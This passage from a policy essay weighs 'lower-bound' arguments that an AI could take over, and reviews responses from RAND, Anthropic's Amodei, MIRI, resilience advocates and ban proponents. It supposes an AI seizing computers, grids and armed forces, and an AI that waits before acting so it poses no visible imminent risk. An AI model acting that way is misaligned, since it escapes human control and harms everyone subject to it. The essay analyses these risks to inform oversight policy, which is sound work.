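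The argument from superior skill can't meet the first condition, because it contains no specific steps for the builder to block. It can support limits on how capable a system may be, or on how much access any system gets. But whoever proposes those limits has to defend the claim that the system would win by some unknown method, and can't ask the builder to rule out possible methods one by one.

### Positions in the current debate

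Vermeer, who led RAND's search for an extinction scenario, opposes shutting down AI as a precaution. In Scientific American, he argues that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and that we shouldn't give those up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never became a threat.

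Lower-bound arguments identify the routes that Vermeer's measures would block. They don't establish his case against a shutdown, which requires comparing AI's benefits with the expected loss. "Highly uncertain" doesn't mean improbable, and his team doubted the value of probability forecasts. People who greatly value AI's benefits could still be better off without them if the risk is high enough. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, calls his approach "wait and see", which is unfair because he proposes four measures to take now. But three of them protect against weapons and hazards that an AI might use, and a takeover might not require any of those weapons or hazards.

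Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want societal resilience to become central to managing AI risk. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to depend only on aligning those models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. A lower-bound argument supports their starting point, that a capable system could do great harm if its alignment failed or its user was malicious.

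They need separate support for the premise that society will have time to respond. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Those rejections are useful evidence about today's agents, but we can't infer from them what the next models will be unable to do. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that countries prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform those that won the initial race. But resilience against a takeover has to work beforehand, by making computers, power grids and armed forces harder to seize, which would raise the capability threshold in a lower-bound argument.

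Amodei comes closest to the engineers' approach. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted releases blocked or reversed if a model did not meet high safety standards. His November essay goes further, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block training as well as release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

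The exact wording of a law decides who carries the burden of proof. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic offered to lawmakers in October would have let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An AI that waited before acting might pose no imminent risk until it was too late to stop. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes.

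A lower-bound argument gives Amodei the premise that loss of control is credible enough to test for. He needs other evidence to show that tests can reveal what a model can do, and that a developer who passes them has made the risk acceptably small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the claim about risk without arguing for it. The complaint seems fair, and Amodei also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a pause. His company has at least accepted some delay. Stanton reports that it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on improving future ones, and that it moved the next training run from November to January.

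Advocates of a ban draw the strongest conclusions from lower-bound arguments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that countries halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, while people keep using today's safe applications. If a superintelligence could win by methods nobody can foresee, passing tests for the known methods doesn't show that it is safe, and the safest course is not to build one.

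Showing that an AI could take over doesn't show that it would try, that alignment would fail, or that a ban would hold and do less harm than it prevents. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a campaign page, supports prohibition by citing experts who rank the danger with nuclear war. But the well-known 2023 statement that makes this comparison, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, calls only for making it a global priority to reduce the risk, so many people could sign it and still oppose a ban.

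MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends first building an "off switch", the ability to monitor advanced AI development and halt it if necessary. People could support this without agreeing that a halt is needed. Building the switch should cost much less than using it, so a much lower probability of takeover would justify it. MIRI suggests that a disaster widely recognised as a warning might persuade governments to use the switch. The AI in a lower-bound argument might give no such warning, so governments would also need to decide in advance which test results or incidents would be enough for a halt.
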